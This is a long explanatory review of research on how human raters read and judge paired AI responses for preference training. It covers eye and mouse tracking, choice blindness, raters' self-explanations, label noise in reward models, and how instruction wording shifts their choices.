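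The tracker produces a long list of times and screen positions. *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading* (Jakobi, Reich and colleagues, 2026) describes how software turns such a list into information about words. The software groups consecutive positions into fixations when they are close together or when the eye was moving slowly. It then matches each fixation to a word, using a map of the area each word occupies on the screen, and adds up the time spent on each word.

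Suppose a rater reads the false sentence from the earlier example, which ends with "including 1900". She looks at "1900" for 310 milliseconds, goes back to "divisible" for 260, returns to "1900" for 200 and then continues to the next sentence. Researchers could describe her reading of "1900" in several ways:

| Measure | What it includes | Value for "1900" |
|---|---|---:|
| First fixation duration | The first stop on the word | 310 ms |
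| Total reading time | Every stop on the word | 510 ms |
| Go-past time | All stops from first reaching the word until moving beyond it, including those on earlier words | 770 ms |
| Number of fixations | How many times the eyes stopped on the word | 2 |

The results also depend on the software's settings. If it discards stops shorter than 150 milliseconds, rather than 50, it may record a word as skipped when the reader looked at it briefly. Schotter and Dillon cite Eskenazi's review of 185 articles, which found that researchers most often set the minimum at 80 milliseconds but had published no rationale for the cut-offs they used. In Eskenazi's own tests, though, changing the cut-off did not affect which results were statistically significant.

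Another problem with long texts is vertical drift, in which the recorded gaze positions slip up or down during a session and the software can assign a fixation to the wrong line. Researchers try to prevent this by leaving wide gaps between lines and regularly checking the calibration. They can also correct the positions afterwards. Carr and colleagues compared ten correction methods and found that some worked well, but their success varied between recordings.

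### Uncovering the text with a mouse

Eye tracking precise enough to follow reading usually requires a laboratory, since webcams are generally too imprecise. Wilcox, Ding and colleagues (2024) present an alternative that works in a web browser in *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)*. The program blurs the text except for a small area around the cursor, so people have to move the mouse along the lines to read. It records the cursor's position and calculates how long the reader spent on each word.

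To test the method, Wilcox and colleagues had people read passages for which other researchers had already collected eye-tracking data. The mouse times for each word correlated well with the eye-tracking times, and did so better than times from self-paced reading, in which people typically press a key to reveal each new word. Mouse tracking also lets readers skip words and go back, as they can in ordinary reading.

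The cursor doesn't move exactly as the eyes do, though. People sometimes stopped on individual words, but at other times they moved the mouse steadily along the line and slowed at difficult places. Their eyes could also move within the clear area while the mouse stayed still. *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025) therefore calls one of its mouse measures "reveal time", to distinguish it from the time the eyes rest on a word.

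### A thousand comparisons under the cursor

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, used mouse tracking to create PreferRead, a dataset of raters' reading. They took 1,000 pairs of responses from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. They recruited 300 native English speakers online, gave each of them ten pairs, and had three people judge every pair.

The prompt appeared above the two responses, and all the text was blurred. The instructions were to read as normally as possible, and to read the dialogue and both responses carefully to decide which response was more helpful. Participants could re-read anything. After each choice, they selected a reason, such as "more accurate" or "more concise".

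Participants re-read something in 54% of the comparisons. The researchers counted a re-read when someone left the prompt or a response for another part of the screen and later returned to it for at least a second. Going back over a paragraph before leaving the response didn't count, so the figure misses some of the checking a careful rater might do.

They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38% of cases, compared with 25% for the one they rejected and 26% for the prompt. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people were confirming their choice before submitting it. If so, a rater who likes the polished account of leap years may go back to it to check that she likes it, without looking for errors.

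The researchers also measured word coverage, the share of words on which the cursor rested for at least 160 milliseconds. It averaged 55% for the responses and 59% for the prompts. People may have read more than this, since they may have passed quickly over words such as "the" or read several words while the cursor rested on one. Someone who swept the mouse steadily along a line could have read all of it and still had a low score.

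Participants rarely skipped words near the beginning of a response, but they skipped more and more as it went on. Short, predictable words can't easily explain this unless they are more common towards the end. Participants may have stopped reading or moved the mouse faster, and either way they probably gave the later text less attention. An error in the third paragraph is therefore less likely to affect the verdict than the same error in the first.

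Raters also skipped more in rejected responses than in chosen ones. The averages were 21.7 and 15.6, though it is unclear from the paper whether these are words or percentages. De Langis and colleagues think people often recognised the weaker response early and saw no need to finish it. But skipping could also lead to rejection, if a rater loses patience with a response and never reaches its best part.

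The instructions asked every rater to read both responses carefully, but this was not enough to make people finish them. The request may have helped a little, but the study had no group without it for comparison. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of responses. This would give raters a reason to read to the end, though they might focus on what the questions are likely to cover rather than on the quality of the writing.

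### Reading patterns and agreement

The raters in PreferRead didn't agree very closely with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. Their choices matched the original labels 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed switched more often between the two responses. Raters who disagreed also moved between parts of the screen slightly more often (2.56 moves on average versus 2.42) and read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word versus 315). De Langis and colleagues interpret re-reading as a sign of careful work and repeated switching as a sign of indecision.

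The pairs may account for some of this. When two responses are almost equally good, raters are likely to hesitate and to disagree with each other, even if the hesitation doesn't cause the disagreement. A developer who discarded the work of every rater who switched back and forth might therefore lose the most difficult comparisons.

Word coverage was nearly the same whether raters agreed (58%) or disagreed (57%), which the researchers take as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the quality of ratings. But agreement is a poor test of whether raters noticed an error. If three raters all stop before the false claim about 1900, they may agree on the wrong response. To find out how much skimming harms ratings, researchers would need to know what was wrong with the text that raters skipped.

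### One response at a time

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked raters' eye movements instead. They used prompts and responses from OpenAssistant Conversations, a public dataset that volunteers wrote and ranked. For each of 360 prompts, they selected the two responses furthest apart in the volunteers' ranking. Participants were probably judging answers that people had written in the role of an assistant. The paper describes the responses as written by a language model, but it also calls the dataset "human-generated", and one of its examples contains spelling and grammar mistakes.

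The final data came from 24 people, all with at least a master's degree. Each judged 30 pairs and could decline up to 15 prompts they didn't feel qualified to assess. They saw the prompt, read and rated the responses one at a time, and then chose between them without seeing the two side by side.

The tracker recorded 60 gaze positions a second, or about a dozen per ordinary fixation. The software assigned each fixation to the nearest word. Participants looked at a cross before every response, and the researchers used any difference between the cross's position and the recorded gaze position to adjust the fixations that followed.

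They also corrected for vertical drift. If a fixation seemed to land further right than the previous one but on a different line, the software moved it to the previous fixation's line. This suits steady left-to-right reading, but a person skimming diagonally down the page would make the same movement, and the software would record her as having continued along the line. The correction could hide some of the skipping that matters most for long responses.

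The responses averaged 58 words, and participants did not fixate on about 51% of the words. Schotter and Dillon say readers usually skip around 30%. The participants may have been skimming, but the eye tracker could also have missed some fixations or assigned them to the wrong words.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues then compared the better response in each pair with the worse one. People reading the worse responses had longer first fixations on words, longer total reading times and more fixations per word. The differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

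"Worse" here means ranked lower by the original volunteers. The participants' own choices agreed with that ranking in only 58% of trials, so in about two-fifths of trials they preferred the "worse" response. The finding is therefore mainly about how people read responses that others had ranked lower, and is weaker evidence of how they read responses they rejected themselves.

The text itself may explain part of the difference. The researchers used a language model to predict reading times from the words of each response. The model had not been trained on data from people choosing between responses, but it also predicted longer total reading times for the lower-ranked ones, with a smaller difference. Clumsy or unusual wording could slow any reader, whether or not they were judging quality. Longer words can't be the reason, because the higher-ranked responses had longer words on average.

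Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also compared human reading times with "attention" in language models, the numerical weights that determine how much each word influences the processing of others. The two were correlated, more strongly in models that process a whole passage at once than in those that generate text from left to right. This correlation may help predict where people look, but it does not explain why they look there.

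### More skipping and slower reading

People in PreferRead skipped more of the responses they rejected, whereas people in OASST-ETC spent longer per word on the lower-ranked ones. These findings are compatible, because a reader can skip more of a response and still spend longer on each word she reads. For example, she might read 45 words of a 60-word response she prefers, at half a second each, and only 30 words of a 60-word response she rejects, at 0.6 seconds each.

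The reading time reported in OASST-ETC seems to leave out skipped words, so skipping more of a response wouldn't lower it. Participants averaged 0.78 fixations per word across all words but looked at only 49% of them, which is about 1.6 fixations for each word they looked at. At roughly a third of a second per fixation, that is close to the reported 0.53 seconds per word.

The two tasks also gave raters different reasons to stop reading. In PreferRead, a rater who already liked one response could stop reading the other halfway through. In OASST-ETC, she had to rate the first response before seeing the second, so she couldn't yet know which she would prefer. Rating each response separately may have encouraged her to read both fairly, though she could still skim.

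### How much gaze reveals about thought

Reading researchers commonly assume an "eye–mind link", meaning that where someone looks reflects what she is processing. Schotter and Dillon describe plenty of evidence for it. People look longer at rare words than at common ones. They also slow down at "carrot" in a sentence about using a pump to inflate a large carrot, but they slow down less, or not at all, if the story is about a cartoon world. The word is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how readers understand it.

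Another example is "While Mary bathed the baby spat up on the bed". Readers first assume that Mary bathed the baby. At "spat up" they have to change their interpretation, and they look longer there and go back to earlier words more often. In experiments like these, the researcher knows where the difficulty is and averages over many readers. It is much harder to tell from one rater's pause what she was thinking.

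People can process a word without looking directly at it. They partly see the next word before their eyes reach it, which is one reason they can skip it. A difficult word can also affect how they read the next one, and a word that is odd but possible may slow them down only later. A rater who doubts the claim about 1900 might hesitate in the following sentence rather than at the claim itself.

People can also look without taking much in. When readers zone out, their eyes continue across the text, but rare words slow them down less than usual. The radiologists who looked at the gorilla without reporting it are a more extreme case. When a reader's eyes jump back, the reason isn't always clear. She may have misread a word, doubted a claim, or just wanted time to think.

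PreferRead contains a good example of this ambiguity. A user asked for flavourings to mix into beef patties, and one response digressed into a discussion of mayonnaise as a weapon. One rater lingered over that phrase and chose the response anyway. She almost certainly noticed that it was odd, but we can't tell from her reading time how it affected her choice. She may have been amused by it, or thought it a fault that the rest of the response made up for.

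Recordings are more conclusive when a rater hasn't looked at a passage than when she has. If text stays blurred except near the cursor, a rater who never moves the cursor near the third paragraph can't read it, so she can't have noticed the error there. An eye tracker can provide similar evidence if her gaze stays well away from the paragraph and the recording is accurate. If she has looked at the paragraph, we need other evidence of what she noticed.

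### Short responses and a single instruction

Both studies used fairly short texts. A typical comparison in PreferRead had 356 words, including the prompt, and the longest had 825. The researchers excluded the longest tenth of the available items to limit the burden on participants. With longer responses, people might skip even more of the text, or they might use headings to find the parts they care about. We can't tell which from either study.

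Mouse tracking may also change how people read. Of 68 people who answered a survey after trying the interface, 20 mentioned the tracking. Eight of them liked it, some because the small window helped them focus, and seven complained that it slowed them down. Slower reading makes a response harder to finish, so PreferRead may exaggerate how much raters normally skip. The blur also stops raters from glancing over a whole response before deciding where to start.

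Each study gave all its participants the same instructions, so neither can show whether asking which response is "more accurate" makes raters read further down a response than asking which is "more helpful". This is their most important limitation for studying the effect of wording. Comparing the two studies wouldn't help much, because their texts, participants, equipment and screen layouts also differed. Reading research more widely has the same problem, as Jakobi and colleagues found that the task varies between datasets along with much else.

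## Can raters' explanations and choices show what they noticed?

Asking raters what they noticed costs much less than recording where they looked, and some projects, including *HelpSteer3-Preference* and PreferRead, already collect raters' reasons. A rater who writes "A is wrong about 1900" has almost certainly noticed the error. A rater who writes "B is clearer" may have missed the error, or noticed it and mentioned something else.

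Developers might also want explanations to show how much the error affected a rater's choice. To explain that, the rater has to know what influenced her as well as what was in the text, and people are often wrong about what influenced them.

### Stockings, a novel and a job application

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people usually explain a judgment by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would, rather than by remembering how they reached it. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Raters who favour whichever response is on the left might similarly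 explain their choice by pointing to the response's content.

Two other experiments used longer texts. In one, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. For some students, the researchers cut a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. The cuts made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene. Yet when the researchers showed the crib passage again to students who had read it, 86% said it had increased the scene's impact, so these students knew the passage was there but were wrong about its effect.

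In the other, by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long file about someone applying to be a counsellor. The researchers varied five things, including whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, or mentioned that she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and then said how each fact had influenced their ratings. The correlation between their accounts and the effects the researchers measured was 0.94 for her intelligence, −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for her sympathy, and 0.11 for her flexibility.

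People who hadn't read the file and only guessed how such facts would influence them did about as well as the readers on every rating. Nisbett and Wilson think the readers were right about intelligence only because everyone knows that good grades suggest it. By the same logic, raters' explanations may be more reliable for accuracy than for tone or overall helpfulness, since it is more obvious what should affect a judgment of accuracy.

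These experiments probably understate how much insight people have into their own judgments. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Critics have also reanalysed the job-application data and found evidence that readers had some insight into their judgments.

More recent evidence gives self-report more support. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) compares the weight people said they gave each attribute of the options with the weight estimated from their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. People can therefore know a good deal about how they weigh attributes, at least in controlled settings where the researchers have specified the attributes. A rater reading two long responses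 has to identify the features herself before she can weigh them.

### Explaining a choice they didn't make

A more direct test is to ask people to explain a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. On three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

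People spotted only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% including those they identified afterwards. The researchers called this failure choice blindness. Some explanations cited features that only the wrong face had, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said he had chosen the photograph for the woman's dark hair. Others gave a reason that fit only the original choice, such as a smile, although the woman in the swapped photograph was solemn. On average, explanations of swapped choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones.

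How often people notice that their choice has been swapped depends on the material. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps overall. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but 18% between sad ones.

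Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on raters. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from Bai and colleagues' data, shown side by side. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one response under a heading saying that the participant had selected it as the better one, and asked why. On four of those ten pages, it was the response they had rejected. The page didn't show the other response or which side this one had been on.

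Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Wu gives a margin of error of 86% to 94%, but calculates it as if 200 different people had each seen one swap. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the 18 objections came from just 11 people. The reasons that participants gave are more informative than the headline figure:

| What the participant wrote about the swapped response | Number of swaps | Share |
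|---|---:|---:|
| Said it was not the one they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Gave reasons too vague to match to either | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, the user had asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response about Venus shining in the morning sky. The page then showed the rejected response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this response as "specific and accurate". That praise can't explain the original choice, and it suggests that the participant didn't check the facts carefully.

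About a fifth of the explanations therefore didn't show why the person had made their choice. In about a third, people described what they had actually liked, even with the wrong response in front of them. Even without a swap, a researcher couldn't have learned what people noticed from the vague explanations, such as "Good response. I like it".

### Undetected or unreported?

Some of the participants who didn't object may have noticed the swap. When Wu questioned participants at the end, nine who had let all four swaps pass described the manipulation. Not objecting doesn't prove that they were unaware, just as denying having seen a line didn't prove it for people in Nartker and colleagues' experiments.

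Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, to look for signs that people had noticed changes they didn't report. Across two experiments, 64 people chose between photographs on a screen, and the researchers swapped eight of each person's 30 choices. Pupils widened when a swapped picture appeared, whether or not the person mentioned it. Some people later admitted noticing swaps they hadn't reported.

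Grassi and colleagues conclude that people in such experiments mostly detect the swaps but hesitate to mention them. They may think they pressed the wrong key or that the odd picture is part of the experiment. The evidence that some people keep quiet is good, but wider pupils could also reflect a vague surprise that the person couldn't have put into words. The numbers are also small, with only 11 people in the first experiment supplying pupil data for swaps they never reported.

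Wu argues that the distinction between missing a problem and not mentioning it doesn't matter for training, because developers record only the label. It matters a lot for research on noticing, because a rater who saw a problem and said nothing should count as having seen it.

The 91% figure also doesn't directly measure how many labels are wrong, because participants made their choices before the swap and those choices may have been sensible. Nor does it show how often raters invent reasons in ordinary work, when the response in front of them is the one they chose.

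The study has other limits. The responses had at most 500 characters, or roughly 80 words, and professional rating tools often keep both responses in view. Language models classified the explanations. Two models always agreed on whether a participant had objected, but that is easier to judge than which of two responses a brief reason refers to. Wu checked those classifications by hand, and further checks by other models changed 13 of them.

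### When labels go wrong without anyone noticing

Wu also studied how unreliable labels affect a reward model, using a separate simulation that included none of the 50 participants' choices. Wu took 160,800 pairs from Bai and colleagues' data, reversed a random share of the labels, and trained two reward models of different sizes on the result.

The usual check on a reward model is accuracy, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the response that raters preferred. With 30% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points. But the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses had already halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. The larger model's gap halved when about 33% were wrong.

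To test the practical effect, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. A reward model trained with half its labels reversed did no better than picking at random, as judged by a model trained on the original labels. But it gave its picks higher scores when it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen apparent progress.

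Raters' real mistakes would be systematic, not random. If raters overlook the false claim about 1900 because Response A is so polished, their mistakes all favour polished responses, and a reward model can learn that preference. The model's measured accuracy might not fall at all if the labels used to test it come from raters who miss the same errors.

### Highlighting and thinking aloud

A rater can also mark the passages that she likes or dislikes. This ties her opinion to particular words, unlike a general remark about clarity. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four people did this with long responses, ticked reasons for each highlight and then chose the better response in each pair. It took them 455 seconds per pair on average, compared with 419 seconds for a simple choice.

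The four raters marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per response and only 0.5 liked ones. When all four judged the same responses, they agreed moderately on which was better but hardly at all on the exact passages. CH-Wang and colleagues note that nobody had asked the raters to mark everything, so a rater might leave out a fault that she would readily acknowledge if someone pointed it out. A highlight on "1900" is therefore good evidence that a rater noticed the error, but a rater who left it unmarked may have noticed it too. Asking raters to mark every false claim would make a missing highlight stronger evidence, but they would then be reading for errors, which they might not otherwise do.

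Highlights are also a poor substitute for eye tracking. In *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles*, de Langis and Kang (2022) recorded the gaze of 20 people reading texts of about 22 words. They told readers that each group of ten texts would share a style, such as politeness, but included two texts in the opposite style. They expected readers to look longer at the words that made the style surprising, and compared the words readers looked at longer with those that other people had highlighted as contributing to the style.

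The passages people highlighted overlapped little with those where readers' eyes lingered. The number of passages picked by both methods, divided by the number picked by either, was between 0.26 and 0.31. It would have been about 0.33 if each method had picked a random half of the text. In "Thank you for your kind comment", for example, people highlighted "Thank you", while readers' eyes lingered on "your kind comment". A reader can presumably take in a familiar phrase like "thank you" at a glance and still consider it the clearest sign of politeness. But the highlighting and eye tracking involved different people, so individual differences could explain part of the mismatch.

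A rater who thinks aloud comments as she reads, so her comments come closer to the moment of noticing than a later explanation would. If she says "that can't be right" at the sentence about 1900, we know she doubted it before she chose. Thinking aloud also avoids some of the forgetting and invention that psychologists have found when people describe their thoughts after a task. But she may not mention everything she notices, and having to comment could make her read more critically than usual. A researcher comparing two instructions would need some raters to work silently, to check whether talking changed the other raters' choices.

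### Working backwards from choices

Another approach ignores what raters say and estimates from many choices how much each feature of the text counts. The researcher measures how the two responses in every pair differ, for example in length, number of headings and number of false claims, and fits a regression such as

log(P(B) / P(A)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

P(B) and P(A) are the probabilities that a rater chooses each response, and each x is the difference between the responses in one feature. Each b measures how strongly that feature affects the choice when the other features stay the same. If the b for false claims is larger under one instruction than another, false claims influenced raters' choices more under the first instruction.

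That influence depends on both noticing and weighting. Raters who care a lot about errors but seldom spot them can produce the same b as raters who spot most errors and care less. Features also tend to occur together in real responses. If responses with more headings also have more errors, it may be hard to separate their effects with a regression. The regression also can't account for features that nobody measured.

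Planting a feature solves the second problem. The researcher makes two versions of Response A that are identical except that one says 1900 was a leap year and the other correctly says it wasn't. Some raters compare the version with the error to Response B, and others compare the correct version to Response B. Any reliable difference between the two groups' choices must come from the error. The researcher also knows exactly where the error is and can ask raters about it.

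### Two ways to get from 50% to 56%

A little arithmetic shows why that question is necessary. Let n be the probability that a rater notices the error in A, and c the probability that she chooses B, the correct response, if she has noticed it. Suppose that raters who miss the error choose B only 30% of the time, because A is more polished. Then

P(B) = nc + 0.3(1 − n).

Say that 40% of raters notice the error when the instruction asks for the more helpful response, and 80% of those choose B. Overall, 0.32 + 0.18 = 50% choose B. The researcher then adds a line about accuracy to the instruction, and the figure rises to 56%. Either of two changes could produce this:

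| | Notice the error (n) | Choose B after noticing (c) | Choose B overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original instruction | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| More raters notice the error | 52% | 80% | 56% |
| The error counts for more | 40% | 95% | 56% |

Collecting more labels for this pair would not distinguish the two explanations, and neither would comparing B with the corrected version of A. That comparison shows how often people choose B when there is no error to notice (presumably about 30% of the time), so the researcher can calculate that the error's influence has grown from 20 to 26 percentage points. But that influence equals n(c − 0.3), which is 0.26 under both explanations.

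Right after raters choose, the researcher can ask them, "Did either response contain a false statement? If so, what was it?" If the new instruction helped people notice the error, about 52% should identify it. If it only made the error count for more, the figure should stay near 40%. The researcher should hide the responses before asking, since otherwise raters may find the error only because of the question.

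The choices of raters who identified the error also give a rough estimate of c. The estimate is rough because people who spot errors may differ from those who don't, for example by knowing more about calendars or caring more about facts. And since raters answer from memory, someone who noticed the error but forgot it will count as having missed it.

The instruction could also change the 30%. A rater told that accuracy comes first might be less impressed by headings and a friendly analogy, and so choose B more often without noticing anything wrong with A. The researcher can check for this by giving both instructions to raters who see the corrected version.

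### Seeing more errors or reporting more

An instruction that mentions accuracy might also make raters more willing to call something an error. If so, more of them will report the false claim about 1900, but more will also object to true claims. The researcher can measure this by asking raters who saw the corrected version whether the same passage contained a false statement. A "yes" counts as a hit if the rater saw the error and as a false alarm if the rater saw the corrected passage.

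Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure of sensitivity called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. In this model, every passage makes the reader suspicious to some degree, which varies from one reading to the next, and she reports an error when her suspicion exceeds her threshold. d′ is the difference between her average suspicion of the false passage and of the true one, measured in standard deviations. Lowering the threshold increases both hits and false alarms but doesn't change d′.

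Suppose the original instruction gives 40% hits and 10% false alarms. Then d′ is −0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.03. If the new instruction gives 52% hits and 16% false alarms, d′ is 0.05 − (−0.99), or about 1.04. Raters have become more willing to report errors but hardly any better at telling false statements from true ones. If false alarms had stayed at 10%, d′ would have risen to 1.33, a real improvement.

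Calculating d′ assumes that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width, which is doubtful when the error depends on a single fact. Raters who know the century rule may be almost certain that the claim is false, while those who don't may have no suspicion. A single d′ for all raters wouldn't describe either group well. It would help to ask raters at the end whether they knew the rule.

### One useful answer per rater

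Each group needs about 270 independent judgments for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 52% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the resulting change in choices, from 50% to 56%, would take nearly 1,100 per group. Asking about the error therefore requires fewer judgments, and it is also more informative, but the researcher also needs people to judge the corrected version so that she can count false alarms.

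The figure of 270 assumes that every judgment comes from a different person. Judgments by the same rater tend to be alike because some people are more careful than others, so another judgment from the same rater adds less information than one from a new rater. With m judgments per rater and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of judgments is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If each rater judges ten pairs and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and each group needs about 510 judgments from 51 people.

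That would still be much cheaper than recruiting 270 people, but it works only if the detection question doesn't affect what raters do next, and it almost certainly does. A rater who has been asked about false statements will probably look for them in the next pair, whatever her written instruction is. If one group's instruction mentions accuracy and the other's doesn't, the question gives both groups the same hint, which is likely to shrink the difference the researcher wants to measure.

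Johansson and colleagues had a similar problem because people who caught them swapping a photograph became suspicious. They therefore also calculated detection rates excluding all trials after a person's first detection. In an earlier version of the experiment, with five swaps per person, this reduced the rate from 32% to 20%. The researchers had no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them.

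In the safest design, each rater judges several ordinary pairs and then a last pair containing the planted error, and the researcher asks about the error only after that. The earlier pairs still provide choices for a regression, but each rater gives only one useful answer about noticing, so the researcher needs the full 270 people per group.

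## Does wording the question differently change raters' answers?

Several groups of researchers have given people different instructions for the same items and compared the answers. None of them also asked people about a planted error, so most of their results concern the labels people chose, though a few hint at what people noticed. People also change their answers when the wording stays the same, so a wording effect has to be distinguished from that variation.

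### The same question three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which 87 people compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one response in each pair drew on personal information about the participant. Participants could rate either response slightly or much better, or rate the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

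The raters preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They were more consistent when they had first called a response much better (74%) than slightly better (59%). Some of the mismatches may have been ties the second time, not reversals. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would put the overall rate between about 57% and 79%, but the true range is wider because only ten people took part.

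If a researcher rewords a question between two sessions and a third of the answers change, she has learned almost nothing about the effect of the wording, because about a third might have changed anyway. Giving each wording to a separate large group avoids this problem because random changes in both directions tend to cancel out, though they also hide part of any real effect.

A simple model shows how much. Imagine that each rater has a settled preference between A and B, but on any occasion has a probability e of choosing the other one. She gives the same answer twice if both answers match her preference or neither does, so

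(1 − e)² + e² = 0.68,

which makes e 20%. Now suppose a new instruction changes the settled preference of 10% of raters from A to B. The share who choose B rises by only 10 × (1 − 2e) = 6 percentage points. Detecting that smaller difference takes nearly three times as many raters. In reality e isn't the same for every pair, and these figures suggest it is higher when the responses are close.

### New labels, typing errors and a request to be careful

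Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested whether small changes to an instruction affect people as much as they affect language models. People recruited online judged how offensive a text was or which emotion it conveyed. The answers are partly subjective, so one rater might see joy in a sentence about running into a partner at 2 a.m. and another might see surprise.

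The researchers wrote a basic instruction for each task and then varied it. They say they used five versions per task, but their results list six changed versions. Ten people judged each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task. The table shows which changes produced significantly different answers from the basic instruction.

| Change to the instruction | Offensiveness | Emotion |
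|---|---|---|
| Different labels | Yes | Yes |
| Request for a confidence score | Yes | No |
| Labels in reverse order | Yes | Not tested |
| Typing error in a label | Not tested | Yes |
| Request to be careful | No | Yes |
| Small change to a conjunction | No | No |
| Definition of the task | Not tested | No |

Li and colleagues conclude that new answer labels had a particularly strong effect on both people and models. For people, they tried changing the number of options, making the options stronger or milder, and replacing them with synonyms. Some of this effect is unavoidable. If a scale gains a level between two existing ones, some people will choose it even though their opinion of the text hasn't changed. We can't learn anything about what raters noticed from this change in how they record a judgment.

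They also conclude that typing errors and reversed labels affected people less than they affected the models. Both changes still made a significant difference to people's answers.

The researchers measured the size of each effect with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of answers and is zero when their proportions are identical. It averaged 0.33 for people and 0.22 for the five language models. But they collected 100 answers per text from each model and only ten from people, and small groups differ more by chance. If half of all raters would call a text offensive, two groups of ten with identical instructions would differ by at least two "offensive" answers about half the time.

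Much of the 0.33 is therefore probably noise. People's answers differed from the baseline by roughly the same amount whatever the researchers changed, which supports this. The standard deviation of the divergence across versions was 0.04 for people and 0.16 for models. The significance tests suggest some real effects, but they pooled answers across texts. Each person judged 20 texts, so a few unusually sensitive people in one group could have influenced many answers.

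Asking people to be careful is the change most likely to have affected what they noticed, because it might have made them read a text twice. It might equally have made them reconsider a label without reading any more slowly. The researchers didn't record how people read the texts, and the same request had no significant effect on judgments of offensiveness.

### From a question to a learned reward

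In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues changed the question and examined how the change affected training. Their participants judged the paths of a delivery vehicle on a small map rather than text. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin it collected and gained 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules by driving the vehicle, then chose between short paths shown in pairs.

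We can compare paths in at least two sensible ways. Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its goal. On path A, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. On path B, it makes three moves towards the goal and collects nothing, for a total of −3. Path A has more points so far, but path B leaves the vehicle much closer to the 50-point prize.

An algorithm that learns from people's choices has to assume how they made them. It can assume that they compared the points on each path, which researchers call partial return. Or it can assume that they compared regret, the cost of every move that was worse than the best one available:

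regret = sum over all moves of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V*(s) is the highest expected number of points the vehicle can earn from its current position s, and Q*(s, a) is the highest expected number if it first makes move a. Path B has a regret of 0. Path A has a regret of 4, because it lowers the best possible total from 45 to 41. The algorithm puts the difference between the paths into the same σ formula that reward models for text use. The formula predicts that 88% of people will choose A if they compare points, but only 2% if they compare regret.

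The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups of nine, which judged the same pairs but answered different questions:

| Question | What the researchers wanted people to consider |
|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | Nothing in particular |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Points on the path |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret |

Choices by people who answered the question about immediate outcomes fitted the points model better than the neutral group's did, by a small but statistically significant margin. Choices by people who answered the question about decision-making fitted the regret model slightly better, but that difference could have been due to chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people without any special instruction already tended to judge by regret, which may have left little room for the question to increase that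 tendency.

They then trained reward functions on each group's choices and worked out how a vehicle would drive if it maximised those rewards. They scored the driving on a scale where 0 is as good as random movement and 1 is the best possible, and counted how often the score exceeded 0.9. Both reworded questions led to scores above 0.9 more often than the neutral question did, provided the algorithm assumed that raters chose in the way the question encouraged. The researchers judged this from graphs without a statistical test, so the benefit is plausible but not well established.

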